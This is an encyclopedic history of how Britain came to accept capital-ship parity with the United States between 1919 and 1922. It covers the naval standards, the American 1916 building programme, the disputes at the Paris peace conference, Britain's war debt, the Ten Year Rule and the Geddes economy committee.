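# Britain's acceptance of naval parity with the United States, 1919–1922

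## Battleships, naval standards and the fleets of 1919

Between 1919 and 1922 the British government decided to accept an American battle fleet as strong as its own. The Royal Navy had been the largest in the world since the early nineteenth century, and the two countries had fought on the same side until November 1918. Britain agreed to parity in the Five-Power Treaty, also called the Washington Naval Treaty, which it signed with the United States, Japan, France and Italy on 6 February 1922, at the end of a conference in Washington. Parity meant equality only in capital ships and aircraft carriers.

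### Capital ships and command of the sea

A capital ship was a battleship or a battlecruiser, the two kinds of armoured warship that carried the heaviest guns. Their armament was similar, but designers devoted more of a battleship's weight to armour and more of a battlecruiser's to engines. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, puts the typical battleship of 1918 at about 21 knots and the more powerful battlecruisers at 31. The term "capital ship" was fairly new. In 1909 H. H. Asquith, the Liberal Prime Minister, told the House of Commons that he did not know what it meant, and took it to mean a ship fit for the line of battle. Among the smaller types, cruisers scouted for the fleet and protected or attacked merchant shipping, destroyers screened larger ships against torpedoes, and submarines mainly attacked merchant shipping.

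The modern capital ship began with HMS *Dreadnought*, which the navy completed in December 1906. *Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble 1993) describes a ship of 17,900 tons with ten 12-inch guns and turbines that drove it at 21 knots. Eight of the guns could fire to either side, twice as many heavy guns as any other ship afloat could bring to bear. The ship cost £1.8 million. Size and price then rose quickly. The *Queen Elizabeth* class, designed in 1912, displaced 27,500 tons, carried 15-inch guns and cost £2.5 million a ship. The battlecruiser *Hood*, completed in 1920, displaced 41,200 tons.

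Governments compared navies by counting capital ships, partly because each took nearly three years to build, so no country could improvise a battle fleet once a war had begun. Winston Churchill, then First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the navy, gave a tactical reason in March 1912. Hansard's *Navy Estimates, 1912-13* (1912), the official record of the debate, reports his argument that fleets are compared by percentages in peacetime but by subtraction in battle. If sixteen ships fight ten of equal quality and each side loses ship for ship, the stronger navy has six left when the weaker has none. A moderate lead in peace could therefore become complete control in war. By the same reasoning, two equal fleets would destroy each other, so losing a small lead mattered more than the number of ships suggests.

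Counting battleships was an imperfect measure of strength because a new design could devalue existing ships. Sandhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, argues that the *Dreadnought* made every earlier battleship obsolete and so wiped out Britain's lead over Germany. Churchill thought the older ships were still valuable. He told the Commons that they would become more so as both sides lost their newest vessels, and that Britain had more of them. His argument depended on the battle fleets destroying each other, which did not happen in the war of 1914–1918.

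Britain counted battleships because it depended on imported food. According to Gamble, British farms could no longer feed the population from about 1865. In 1903 the Committee of Imperial Defence, the ministers and service chiefs who advised the Cabinet on strategy, studied the danger of invasion and estimated that an enemy would need at least 70,000 men, 200 boats and 48 hours for the crossing, which would give the navy ample time to intervene. The committee worried more about starvation, since an enemy that could stop merchant ships from reaching British ports would not need to land troops.

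"Command of the sea" meant the power to use the shipping routes and deny them to an enemy. Its leading theorist was an American naval officer, Alfred Thayer Mahan, whose *The Influence of Sea Power upon History* appeared in 1890. Mahan held that a country won command by concentrating its strongest ships and destroying the enemy's main fleet, after which the enemy's merchant ships would have to stay in harbour or risk capture. He considered raids on commerce secondary. British officers took up these ideas with enthusiasm, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, First Sea Lord (the navy's professional head) from 1904 to 1910, brought three-quarters of the navy's strength into home waters.

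Geography made this concentration work. As Hall explains, Britain controlled the four sea routes out of Europe: the English Channel, the North Sea, the Straits of Gibraltar and the Suez Canal. By holding them, the navy could confine any European rival and keep the oceans safe for British trade without a superior squadron in every part of the world. This worked only if no major navy grew up outside Europe, and by 1919 there were two.

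### The standards before 1914

In 1889, after an alarm about French naval activity, the government introduced the Naval Defence Act, which provided £21.5 million for a stronger fleet. Ministers also announced a rule for deciding how many ships were enough, the two-power standard. Lord Salisbury, then Prime Minister, described the aim as a fleet "equal to a combination of any two great Powers" that might come against Britain. According to the Churchill Archives Centre, the government had France and Russia in mind, with the United States as a future possibility. For some years the navy exceeded this standard. In 1902, on Gamble's figures, Britain had 42 first-class battleships, while France, Russia and Germany had 44 between them.

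The growth of the German and American fleets after 1900 raised the awkward question of whether the United States counted under the two-power standard. In November 1908 Arthur Lee, a Conservative MP who became First Lord of the Admiralty in 1921, pressed the Prime Minister, Asquith, for a definition. Asquith agreed that the standard meant a margin of 10 per cent over the next two Powers combined, measured in capital ships (Hansard, 1908). Eleven days later Lee asked whether this meant the next two Powers wherever they might be. Asquith thought that it did, under all foreseeable circumstances, which on a plain reading included the United States (Hansard, 1908).

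The United States did not stay in the two-power standard for long. Over the Easter holidays of 1909 Churchill, then President of the Board of Trade, published a letter calling it absurd to build ships against the United States. The Commons debated the contradiction soon afterwards, and Hansard's *Naval Defence (Two-Power Standard)* shows Asquith retreating. He admitted that the Americans had more battleships than Germany and ranked second in the world by simple count. But their bases lay 3,000 miles off, with no coaling stations in between, and he would not give such a fleet the same weight as one based 300 or 400 miles from the British coast. Under existing conditions, he therefore did not count the United States as one of the two Powers.

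Lee answered that a rule with an exception was "a dangerous sham". The Americans had just sent sixteen battleships around the world, so distance was a poor guide to what they could do. Lee said that he, like Asquith, did not expect a war with America. But he argued that a country should measure what other navies were capable of, and that friendships might change faster than shipyards could build ships.

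Lee counted 46 modern British battleships in service and a combined 41 for Germany and the United States. The standard he supported required a 10 per cent margin over that combined total, or about 45 ships, so Britain barely met it. With ships under construction included, Britain had 52 and the other two had 60. The standard then required 66, so Britain would have needed 14 more to meet it.

Hall dates the end of the two-power standard to that same year, 1909, when the Admiralty (the department that ran the navy) realised that it lacked both the money and the shipyard capacity to match Germany and the United States together, and that those two countries were unlikely to form an alliance anyway. In public, however, First Lord Reginald McKenna was still telling MPs in March 1911 that he stood by the 1909 definition, though not the 1908 one (Hansard, 1911). Churchill openly replaced the formula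 in March 1912. He said the two-power rule had made sense when France and Russia were both the next strongest navies and the likeliest enemies. Applied to Europe alone, he argued, it would now give Britain too small a fleet, and people had stretched it to include the United States only to justify the ships they needed against Germany.

The new standard was a 60 per cent margin over Germany in dreadnoughts, or sixteen ships to ten. Churchill added that the Admiralty had been building to this margin for some years, which supports Hall's earlier date. He said the margin applied to new construction and was tolerable only while Britain kept a large lead in older battleships, so it would have to rise as those ships aged. Britain would also lay down two ships for each one Germany added to its declared programme. The standard did not take the United States into account. *Britannia, Columbia and the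 Struggle for Neptune's Trident* (2024) ranks the American navy third in 1914 and notes that the Royal Navy did not regard it as a threat.

The two-power standard had lapsed in practice some years before the war, and in public by 1912. In 1919 Britain still had, and was used to having, a stronger fleet than any other single country, and British ministers gave up that superiority in 1922.

### The fleets in 1919

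The armistice of November 1918 required Germany to send the best of its fleet to be interned at Scapa Flow, the British anchorage in Orkney. The victors could not agree on what to do with the ships. France wanted a share, and the American naval adviser in Paris, Admiral William Benson, feared that any division would increase Britain's lead over the US Navy. The German crews ended the dispute on 21 June 1919 by sinking the ships at their moorings.

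The surviving navies were very unequal. Hall, who takes his figures from the naval historian Arthur Marder, gives the capital ships in service at the start of 1919 and a forecast for five years later:

| | Battleships, 1 January 1919 | Battlecruisers, 1 January 1919 | Total, 1 January 1919 | Forecast in service, 1923–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33 | 9 | 42 | 30 |
| United States | 16 | 0 | 16 | 27 |
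| Japan | 7 | 7 | 14 | 16 |
| France | 7 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| Italy | 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

By this count, Britain had 42 capital ships in January 1919, more than the United States, Japan and France combined. The American and Japanese fleets totalled 30, so the 1908 standard, which required a tenth more than the two combined, would have called for 33. Some historians give a higher British figure. Gamble cites 70, which includes battleships older than the *Dreadnought*.

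Much of Britain's lead was in ageing ships. Almost the whole British fleet dated from before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the only major clash between the British and German battle fleets. In 1920 Britain had only one ship, the *Hood*, that incorporated the lessons naval architects had drawn from the losses there. The United States had authorised sixteen new capital ships in its 1916 programme. If it finished them, Britain would have many ships but too few of the latest kind, roughly the position other navies had been in after Britain built the *Dreadnought*. Hall's forecast shows a British lead over the United States of only three ships by 1923–24, and he adds that the American ships would be more modern and more heavily armed.

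France and Italy were in no position to compete, which left the United States and Japan as possible rivals. Japan had been Britain's ally since 1902, and the United States had been a partner in the war. Both lay outside Europe, so Britain could not contain their fleets as it had contained European ones, by guarding the exits from European waters. The 60 per cent standard, a margin over Germany, was now useless because Germany no longer had a battle fleet. Britain had no working rule for the size of its fleet until March 1920, when ministers announced a one-power standard, a promise to be inferior to no other single navy.

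### The people who decided

David Lloyd George, a Liberal, was Prime Minister from December 1916 to October 1922 and led a coalition that depended on Conservative votes. The Conservative leader, Andrew Bonar Law, was Chancellor of the Exchequer, or finance minister, until January 1919, and then Lord Privy Seal and Leader of the House of Commons until illness forced him out in March 1921. Austen Chamberlain succeeded him as Chancellor in 1919 and as Conservative leader in 1921. Arthur Balfour, a former Prime Minister, was Foreign Secretary until October 1919 and then Lord President of the Council, a senior post without a large department. He led the British delegation at Washington. Churchill had left the Admiralty in 1915. He became Secretary of State for War and Air in January 1919 and Colonial Secretary in February 1921.

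Walter Long became First Lord of the Admiralty in January 1919, and Arthur Lee, by then Lord Lee of Fareham, succeeded him in February 1921. Gamble places Lee among the politically lesser members of the government. Admiral David Beatty, who had commanded the battlecruisers at Jutland and became First Sea Lord in November 1919, was a more influential advocate for the navy. Sir Maurice Hankey was secretary to both the Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence, so he handled most of the papers on naval policy.

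Each December the Admiralty sent the Chancellor a draft of the Navy Estimates, the annual naval budget, and bargained over it with the Treasury before Parliament received the result in February. MPs could embarrass the government over the navy but could seldom change the figures, because the government had a majority. The Cabinet and the Committee of Imperial Defence made the real decisions. Hall found no case between the wars in which the full Cabinet overturned a recommendation of that committee.

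### Chronology, 1916–1922

- **31 May 1916:** The British and German fleets meet off Jutland, without a decisive result.
- **August 1916:** The United States adopts its 1916 programme.
- **11 November 1918:** Germany signs the armistice. Its fleet goes into internment later that month.
- **April 1919:** British and American negotiators in Paris patch up a truce over naval building.
- **21 June 1919:** German crews scuttle their ships at Scapa Flow.
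- **August 1919:** The Cabinet tells the armed services to plan on no great war for ten years, an instruction later known as the Ten Year Rule.
- **March 1920:** Long announces the one-power standard.
- **December 1920:** The Committee of Imperial Defence takes up the future of the capital ship.
- **June–August 1921:** The prime ministers of the Dominions, the self-governing countries of the Empire, meet British ministers in London.
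- **July 1921:** President Warren Harding proposes a conference in Washington.
- **12 November 1921:** The conference opens, and the United States proposes a ten-year halt in capital-ship building.
- **13 December 1921:** Britain, the United States, Japan and France sign the Four-Power Treaty, which is to replace the Anglo-Japanese Alliance.
- **6 February 1922:** The five naval powers sign the Five-Power Treaty.

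## The American building programme and how real the threat was

The American programme grew partly out of a dispute over trade. When President Woodrow Wilson declared the United States neutral in August 1914, American merchants expected to go on selling to both sides, but the British blockade of Germany obstructed this trade. By custom, a country at war could take contraband, meaning cargoes useful to its enemy's war effort, from neutral ships. Britain kept lengthening the list of contraband, as Gamble explains, and from 1915 it also seized goods on their way to neutral ports if their final destination was Germany. British warships brought neutral vessels into port to search them, because a ship lying still at sea was an easy target for submarines. In March 1915 the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the American Secretary of the Navy, declared that no law or custom of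 war at sea allowed this.

Wilson protested more strongly against German submarine attacks, which killed people, than against the British blockade. But Germany suspended its attacks for a time after the outcry over the liner *Lusitania*, which a submarine sank in May 1915. The blockade stayed in place and, according to *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* (Beiriger, 2017), continued to exasperate Wilson. He also had domestic reasons to expand the navy. A movement for military "preparedness" was gaining support, and he faced an election in November 1916. In December 1915 he asked Congress for ten battleships, six battlecruisers and about 160 smaller warships, to be built over five years.

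Wilson then toured the Midwest to argue for the plan. On the last day, in St Louis, he said that the American navy ought to be "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". The chairman of the Senate's naval committee, Benjamin Tillman, wrote to ask what he meant. Wilson called the phrase "an indiscretion uttered in a moment of enthusiasm", and the official printed text has "most adequate" in place of "greatest". He was less moderate in private that September, when he told Colonel Edward House, his closest adviser, that America should outbuild the British navy and then "do what we please", as Jones (2009) reports in *The Naval Battle of Paris*.

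### What Congress approved in 1916

The plan nearly failed in the House of Representatives. Svonavec, in *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives*, describes a group, mostly from Wilson's own Democratic Party, who wanted the money spent at home and hoped America's example could lead other countries to disarm. They made a deal with the chairman of the naval committee, who thought the five-year plan was an "ethereal dream". An attempt to restore the full programme failed by six votes. On 2 June 1916 the House passed a one-year bill with five battlecruisers and no battleships.

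The Battle of Jutland took place in the same week, and senators used it to argue for and against a larger fleet. A Senate subcommittee restored all sixteen capital ships and cut the building time from five years to three. Voteview's *64th Congress > Senate > Vote 194* records that on 21 July senators voted 61 to 15 for the ten battleships, at no more than $11.5 million each. William Borah of Idaho, who opposed naval expansion before and afterwards, supported the programme because he feared that a weak navy would invite war. In mid-August the House accepted the sixteen ships by 283 votes to 51, as New Zealand's Evening Post reported in *United States Navy* (1916).

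The full programme comprised nearly 200 ships and would cost more than $500 million. Jones estimates that it would have brought the American navy close to the Royal Navy in total strength by 1921, and ahead of it in modern capital ships. But when the United States entered the war in April 1917, German submarines were threatening to cut off Britain's supplies. The American navy needed escorts more than battleships, so it postponed the capital ships and built destroyers. The sixteen capital ships had therefore still not been completed when the war ended, and Britain and the United States no longer had a common enemy.

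### The quarrel in Paris

Wilson had set out fourteen points as his terms for peace in January 1918. The second, freedom of the seas, would have let neutral ships sail anywhere outside territorial waters in war as in peace, unless an international body closed the seas. Britain would have lost the right to blockade an enemy on its own authority. The British Cabinet rejected the point on 26 October 1918, and Lloyd George told Colonel House that the blockade had done almost as much as the armies to break Germany.

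House replied with Wilson's threat to build the strongest navy American resources allowed. Lloyd George answered that Britain would "spend her last guinea" to stay ahead. On 3 November the two men agreed to leave the question to the peace conference, where Wilson dropped it. He later explained that the League of Nations, the international body he wanted the conference to create, would leave no neutrals in a future war and so no neutral rights to define.

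The argument over ships was harder to settle. In October 1918 the Wilson administration had asked Congress for a second three-year programme of ten more battleships and six battlecruisers. Together the two programmes would have produced 32 new capital ships. Wilson told Admiral William Benson, his naval adviser, that he wanted to go to Paris "armed with as many weapons as my pockets will hold". Gamble notes that the bill let the President cancel the ships if he reached a diplomatic agreement. In January 1919 Wilson sent word from Paris to Josephus Daniels, the Secretary of the Navy, that the bill was "essential to our purpose here".

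Benson wanted the ships themselves. In late March Admiral Sir Rosslyn Wemyss, the First Sea Lord, called on Daniels to ask why America was building, and Benson arrived to find him pressing the Secretary for an answer. Daniels wrote later that he had to come between the two admirals. The next day Benson asked Long, the First Lord, whether Britain meant to remain supreme at sea at all hazards. "Well, Admiral, that is about the size of it," Long said. Benson replied that this policy would mean war between the two countries. The exchange comes from a memorandum by Benson dated May 1921, so the wording may be sharper than what the men said at the time.

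Lloyd George could put pressure on Wilson too, because Wilson needed an amendment to the League's founding covenant to protect the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim that European powers should keep out of the western hemisphere. Without it the Senate was unlikely to approve the League. On 26 March Lloyd George told Lord Robert Cecil, his negotiator on the League, to block the amendment until the Americans gave way on ships. Over breakfast on 1 April he told Daniels that if the Americans really believed in the League, "you ought to stop work on your cruisers and dreadnoughts." Daniels said that the United States could not limit its building before the League existed. On 6 April Wilson, who was also at odds with the French over the Rhineland, ordered his ship to be ready to take him home.

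Cecil and House settled the matter by letter. On 8 April Cecil wrote that the League could not begin with an arms race between its two main supporters. He asked whether the United States would abandon or modify its new programme once the treaty was signed, and suggested that the two governments consult each year about their fleets. House answered the next day, with Wilson's approval, that America would give up the 1918 programme but could not alter the 1916 one. On 10 April he added that Wilson did not intend to compete with Britain, and that the American navy would postpone any 1916 ships not yet begun. Gamble thinks this delay was to last until the peace treaty was signed, while Jones thinks it was to last until the two countries reached a naval agreement. Lloyd George then withdrew his objection to the amendment.

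Daniels called the result a draw, and Jones says most historians have agreed, but the two sides' concessions differed in kind. Wilson gave up sixteen ships that Congress had never authorised and kept sixteen that were already authorised. Britain did not have to recognise American equality but received no promise that would prevent that equality. According to the Office of the Historian's *Edward M. House Papers*, House noted in the summer of 1919 that the British government still considered the building programme the first matter to settle with America, ahead of Ireland and the League.

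### Why the American navy wanted equality

Wilson saw the ships mainly as a means of pressure, but his naval officers argued for equality on grounds that did not depend on the League. During the war the United States had been unable to resist British restrictions on its trade, because the Royal Navy was too strong. The officers thought Germany's defeat had made this worse, since Britain no longer had a rival in Europe to keep its fleet at home.

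In April 1919 Benson's staff in Paris argued that the League would succeed only if it could restrain its strongest member, Britain, and that this required another navy equal to the British. They added that every great commercial rival of the British Empire had eventually fought it and lost. The United States, whose merchant fleet had grown enormously during the war, was now such a rival. The historical argument was weak, since America had competed with British trade for most of a century without a war.

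A stronger argument was based on geography. Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, explains that American officers thought they should be ready to fight Britain in the Atlantic and Japan in the western Pacific. Britain and Japan were allies, and in 1921 the General Board was "reasonably certain" that Japan would join Britain in any war against the United States. It recommended a navy equal to Britain's and twice the size of Japan's, or equal to both combined if their alliance continued. In 1909, Arthur Lee had used much the same reasoning about the American fleet.

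The officers also argued that equal fleets would not make the two countries equal at sea, because Britain had naval bases all over the world and five times as many large merchant ships as the United States that it could convert into cruisers. They therefore considered parity in warships the least that America could accept.

### The Admiralty's forecast for 1924–25

British officers instead feared that the American navy would soon overtake their own. In November 1920 the Admiralty asked the Cabinet for eight new capital ships, four to be started in 1921–22 and four the year after. It supported the request with a forecast of the three largest fleets in 1924–25, which Gamble reproduces. The totals in the last row are sums of his figures.

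| Class of capital ship | Britain | United States | Japan | Britain with the eight new ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-Jutland design, over 40,000 tons | 1 | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| At least 30,000 tons, with guns of 14 inches or more | 13 | 11 | 4 | 13 |
| At least 25,000 tons, with guns under 14 inches | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 27 | 16 | 26 |

In the newest class Britain would have only the *Hood* and rank third. In the middle class it would lead the United States by 13 ships to 11, and in the oldest the three navies would be level. Nearly all the American advantage would therefore come from the twelve largest ships of the 1916 programme.

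The British lead in the middle class was weaker than it looks because it depended on ships designed before Jutland, while the eleven American ships included the other four from the 1916 programme, battleships of 32,600 tons with 16-inch guns. *The British Naval Programme* (1921), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Dominion, summarises a speech in which the speaker left these four out of the newest type but rated them considerably more powerful than Britain's *Queen Elizabeth* and *Royal Sovereign* classes.

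Ministers gave Parliament other counts, which differed because they measured different things. In June 1920 Long forecast that in 1925 the United States would have sixteen capital ships with 16-inch guns, the whole 1916 programme, and Britain would have none (Hansard (1920)). In March 1921 Sir James Craig, the Admiralty's financial secretary, counted the ships that would embody the lessons of the war. He told MPs that in 1924 Britain would have one, the United States 18 and Japan 8, with Japan's total rising to 11 in 1925 (Hansard (1921)). The American 18 must include at least two ships from before the 1916 programme.

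Hall's forecast for 1923–24, which counts every capital ship, puts Britain three ships ahead of the United States, while the Admiralty's puts it eleven behind. The two forecasts have the same American and Japanese totals, but Hall's gives Britain 30 ships, twelve more than the Admiralty's, presumably because the Admiralty left out dreadnoughts of less than 25,000 tons.

The fairest comparison probably lies between these two. The smallest dreadnoughts would have been little use against 16-inch guns, but the *Queen Elizabeths* were still powerful ships. In the two upper classes together, Britain would have had 14 ships to America's 23, a serious inferiority though far from twelve to one. Admiral Beatty, by then First Sea Lord, told the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1920 that nine of the newest ships would be enough against twelve American ones, because British ships were better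 designed and the fleet had a better balance of other types.

The same table could have alarmed an American admiral, because Britain and Japan together would have 34 ships to America's 27 even if the United States finished its programme and Britain built nothing.

### How much of the fleet existed

All these forecasts assumed that the United States would complete its ships on time. By the end of 1921 it had finished one of the sixteen. The schedule in the Five-Power Treaty, headed *Replacement and Scrapping of Capital Ships*, lists thirteen American ships with an age of zero, meaning that builders had started but not completed them. Two more were still awaiting completion. The thirteen included all twelve American ships in the Admiralty's newest class, in which Britain's only ship was already at sea.

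The American navy was also short of men, and each new ship would have needed more. Lord Grey, the former Foreign Secretary, whom Lloyd George had sent to Washington, reported in November 1919 that it had 107,400 men against an authorised strength of 177,500. He thought the fleet would need at least a year to become really efficient. Bonar Law told the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1920 that the Americans were still struggling to man their ships.

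Congress had set cost limits for the ships in 1916, but American consumer prices had almost doubled by 1920. The enthusiasm of 1916 had also faded. In December 1920 Senator Borah, who had voted for the big fleet out of fear of war, proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan agree to halve their naval building for five years. The Senate voted unanimously in May 1921 to call for talks with the other two governments, and the House of Representatives followed in June with only a handful of votes against.

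In February 1919 the Admiralty told the War Cabinet in a paper that many Americans would support equality with Britain, but that any attempt at supremacy was a bluff, since the Republicans who now controlled Congress disliked the programme. Jones calls the paper shrewd, and later events bear him out. Long was more cautious. He wrote to Lloyd George the same month that the Americans might be bluffing, but that Britain could not safely assume so.

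### Why unfinished ships still counted

Long's caution made sense because capital ships took so long to build. If Britain waited to see whether Congress would pay for the American ships, and Congress did, Britain would be outnumbered for several years before it could catch up. The Admiralty calculated in 1920 that even an immediate start would leave the navy below the American standard from 1923 to 1925. British ministers therefore had to base their decisions on what the United States could do, and the country was almost certainly rich enough to finish the ships if it chose.

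Britain could not safely build ships to find out whether the American programme was a bluff. The Admiralty warned in a paper of February 1919 that a clumsy British response might set off a wave of patriotic feeling and force the American government to carry out the whole programme, even if Wilson did not really want it. Bonar Law said in December 1920 that new British ships would arouse American pride. A British programme would have cost more than £80 million and might have persuaded Congress to pay for the American one.

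The 1916 programme was also a better bargaining counter than the second programme, which Wilson had taken to Paris. Jones borrows a rule from the bargaining theorist Thomas Schelling that a threat must be credible and in proportion to its purpose. The second programme failed this test once it became clear that the Senate would not approve it. The 1916 programme was already law, and by 1921 British naval attachés and newspaper readers could follow the ships' construction. Congress was reluctant to pay for the ships, which made them easier to give up. In November 1921 the United States offered to scrap most of them in return for the equality that Britain had refused to concede in Paris.

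## War debt, the Treasury and the price of keeping up

Britain's answer to the American ships depended first on money, and Britain had paid for most of the war by borrowing. The national debt had fallen from £798 million in 1903 to £651 million in March 1914, according to 1914-1918-online's *War Finance Great Britain and Ireland*. By March 1920 it had reached £7,829 million, twelve times the 1914 figure, according to official figures in Hansard (1925). Taxes brought in only about 30 per cent of the money the government raised between August 1914 and September 1919, even though the standard rate of income tax rose from 1s. 2d. in the pound (about 6 per cent) to 6s. (30 per cent) and a new duty took up to 80 per cent of "excess" business profits.

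The terms of Britain's war loans made its debt more expensive. Ellison, Sargent and Scott (2019), in *Funding the Great War and the Beginning of the End*, describe three large loans, which paid 3½ per cent in 1914, 4½ per cent in 1915 and 5 per cent in 1917. Investors could exchange earlier loans for later ones, and most did. The 1917 loan therefore came to £2,080 million but raised only £845 million of new money. The rest was existing debt on which the government now paid more interest. Lloyd George later complained that high rates had at one time cost the country up to £100 million a year more than necessary, though his own government had issued the 1917 loan.

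Debt payments took about 14 per cent of the budget before the war and, by Gamble's account, two-fifths of tax revenue afterwards. The naval history website Navy General Board puts the interest at around £1 million a day. At that rate, the £84 million that the Admiralty requested for the whole navy in 1920–21 would have covered twelve weeks of interest.

### Debts abroad and promises at home

Britain owed about £1,027 million of the debt to the United States. On paper it was still a net creditor, because it had borrowed £1,365 million abroad and lent £1,741 million to its allies and the Empire. But £568 million of the loans had gone to Russia, where the Bolshevik government refused to pay. In September 1919 British officials proposed repaying America largely out of what the Allies repaid to Britain. Ellison and colleagues explain that the Americans refused to connect the two debts and expected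 Britain to pay whether or not France and Italy did.

Britain owed a very large sum to the country whose fleet it was trying to match. Lloyd George told the Committee of Imperial Defence in December 1920 that a shipbuilding competition with America "might be ruinous", and in the same argument cited the £1,000 million of war loans. There seems to be little evidence that Washington used the debt as a direct threat over ships, but ministers had it in mind.

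The government had also made expensive promises to voters. Lloyd George had campaigned in 1918 on making Britain a country fit for heroes. In May 1919 a crowd of former servicemen tried to storm the House of Commons, and ministers hurriedly announced plans for 300,000 new homes. They later doubled old-age pensions and extended unemployment insurance. Social services took about 4 per cent of national output in 1914 and about twice that share between the wars.

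These commitments upset the Treasury's plans. It had hoped to bring spending down to £850 million in a "normal year", but by November 1920 the government was spending £250 million more than that. Increases in the army, navy and air force budgets accounted for only about a tenth of the excess. Even so, the services were the easiest place to look for savings, because ministers could not refuse to pay interest and did not want to take back pensions.

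### The Finance Committee and the Ten Year Rule

Pressure on the navy began within a fortnight of the armistice. On 23 November 1918 Bonar Law, then Chancellor, told Sir Eric Geddes, Long's predecessor as First Lord, in a letter that he wanted unnecessary expenditure cut at once. The navy soon learned that it would lose its unlimited wartime credit at the end of March 1919. That month the Admiralty agreed to cancel three sister ships of the *Hood* that were under construction.

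In the summer of 1919 Long asked the Cabinet for £171 million, more than three times the highest pre-war Estimate. He argued that the figure was misleading. About £75 million was for war expenses that would not recur, and £45 million was for pay increases that the Cabinet had already approved. That left £51 million, roughly the cost of the pre-war fleet. The *British Navy Estimates* for 1919–20 support his point about pay: the wage bill had risen from £8.8 million in 1914–15 to £26 million, while the number of men had less than doubled. Hansard (1919) records Long telling MPs in July that the figures represented "the clearing up of war expenditure" and not the government's future policy.

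Austen Chamberlain, the new Chancellor, was not persuaded and proposed to cut £110 million. On 11 August the Cabinet's Finance Committee, a small group under Lloyd George that included Chamberlain and Bonar Law, took up the question without Long or the First Sea Lord present. The committee set a future combined limit of £135 million a year for the three services, of which the navy would have £60 million. It also told the services to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years.

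The full Cabinet adopted both decisions on 15 August and added that the navy should start no new ships. The assumption about war became known as the Ten Year Rule. The Admiralty had wanted such guidance. On 12 August, apparently unaware of what the committee had decided, Long asked his colleagues for how many years the navy could count on peace with other great powers.

The rule let the Treasury object to any costly plan on the ground that, if no great war was coming, the equipment for one could wait. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Gamble quotes, thought the Treasury could kill a proposal just by declaring it contrary to the rule. At first the Admiralty accepted this reasoning. In August 1919 its Board concluded that it would need no new building programme for six years, and it stopped work on ships not due for completion by November.

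Lloyd George also restored "Treasury control", the finance ministry's power to examine and limit other departments' spending, which had largely lapsed during the war. Departments now had to send officers to the Treasury to work on savings and to justify their spending to its representatives. In September 1919 the Treasury surveyed a national budget of £1,490 million and classed £518 million as irreducible. The fighting services were to spend £503 million, a third of the total. The Treasury found no external menace "comparable in gravity to the financial danger" and called for large cuts in the number of ships in commission.

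Historians disagree about how soon this system had real force. DesRosiers (1966), in *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930*, attributes the Treasury's return to power to the end of the war, but he wrote without access to the official papers. Ferris (1989), in *The Triumph of Treasury Control and the Ten-Year Rule, 1925–26*, dates the decisive change to the mid-1920s. The events of 1919–21 fit Ferris's date better. In November 1919 the Finance Committee accepted a revised naval Estimate of £158 million, only £13 million below Long's first request. A year later, despite the rule, the Admiralty asked for eight capital ships, and in July 1921 the Cabinet approved four.

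### What the navy spent

The Admiralty made large reductions. In October 1919 it proposed a fleet of twenty capital ships in full commission and sixteen in reserve, costing £75 million in 1920–21. It attributed £16–17 million of this to leftover war costs and family allowances, which left just under £60 million for the fleet's ordinary expenses. In March 1920 Long presented the resulting Estimates to the Commons as "really and truly economical" (Hansard, 1920). They came to about £84 million and included no new capital ships.

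The table shows the Estimates for the first two years after the war, which the Admiralty and the Treasury argued over, and the navy's actual spending through 1922–23. The spending figures come from DesRosiers, and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Financial year | Navy Estimates | Navy spending | All government spending | Navy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913–14 | – | £48.7m | £197.5m | 25% |
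| 1919–20 | £171m, revised to £158m | £154.1m | £1,665.8m | 9% |
| 1920–21 | £84.5m, revised to £90m | £92.5m | £1,195.4m | 8% |
| 1921–22 | – | £76.0m | £1,079.2m | 7% |
| 1922–23 | – | £58.5m | £812.5m | 7% |

Naval spending fell by more than 60 per cent in three years. It did not drop below the £60 million target of August 1919 until 1922–23, the first financial year after the Washington treaty.

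The navy took a quarter of all government spending in 1913–14 but only about a fourteenth in 1921–22, because the rest of the budget had grown so much. It still cost more in cash than before the war, but prices had nearly doubled. Adjusted with the price index that Ellison and colleagues use for government revenue, the £76 million spent in 1921–22 comes to about £41 million at 1913 prices, less than the navy had spent in 1913–14. The navy was a lighter burden on the country than it had been during the race with Germany, but the country now had a much larger debt.

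### The anti-waste campaign and the Geddes committee

The post-war boom collapsed in the winter of 1920–21, and taxpayers became less patient. There were also many more of them. McDonald (1989), in *The Geddes Committee and the Formulation of Public Expenditure Policy, 1921–1922*, gives an estimate of 3.9 million people liable for income tax in 1919–20, against about 1.2 million before the war. Lord Rothermere, who owned the *Daily Mirror*, led a campaign against government "waste", and his Anti-Waste League won by-elections in Dover, Hertford and Westminster. Two of these seats had belonged to Conservative supporters of the coalition.

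Lloyd George yielded quickly. In June 1921 MPs debated a motion to remove the salary of Christopher Addison, the minister most closely associated with the housing programme. The Prime Minister effectively abandoned him, apparently for fear of a Conservative revolt. In August he appointed a committee of businessmen to find savings across the government, although some ministers objected to using outsiders. Its chairman was Sir Eric Geddes, the former First Lord, and the other members came from shipping and the railways. The committee eventually recommended cuts of almost £87 million from departmental Estimates of about £528 million.

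The committee recommended an immediate cut of £21 million in naval spending, on top of the savings expected from the Washington treaty and the end of war costs. Its report was published on 10 February 1922, four days after the treaty was signed, so it cannot be why Britain had agreed to go to Washington. But the committee was at work throughout the conference, and British ministers knew that the government might still cut funding for the ships they kept through negotiation.

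Some of the committee's reasoning was poor. The committee claimed that the navy had 33,000 more men than it needed, because there were more men per ship than in 1914. According to DesRosiers, the Admiralty replied that before the war the navy had kept a large reserve fleet with very small crews, and had since scrapped most of those ships. The training schools and other shore establishments still needed their staff, so the number of men per ship was bound to rise. Leopold Amery, the Admiralty's financial secretary, called the calculation a "statistical mare's-nest".

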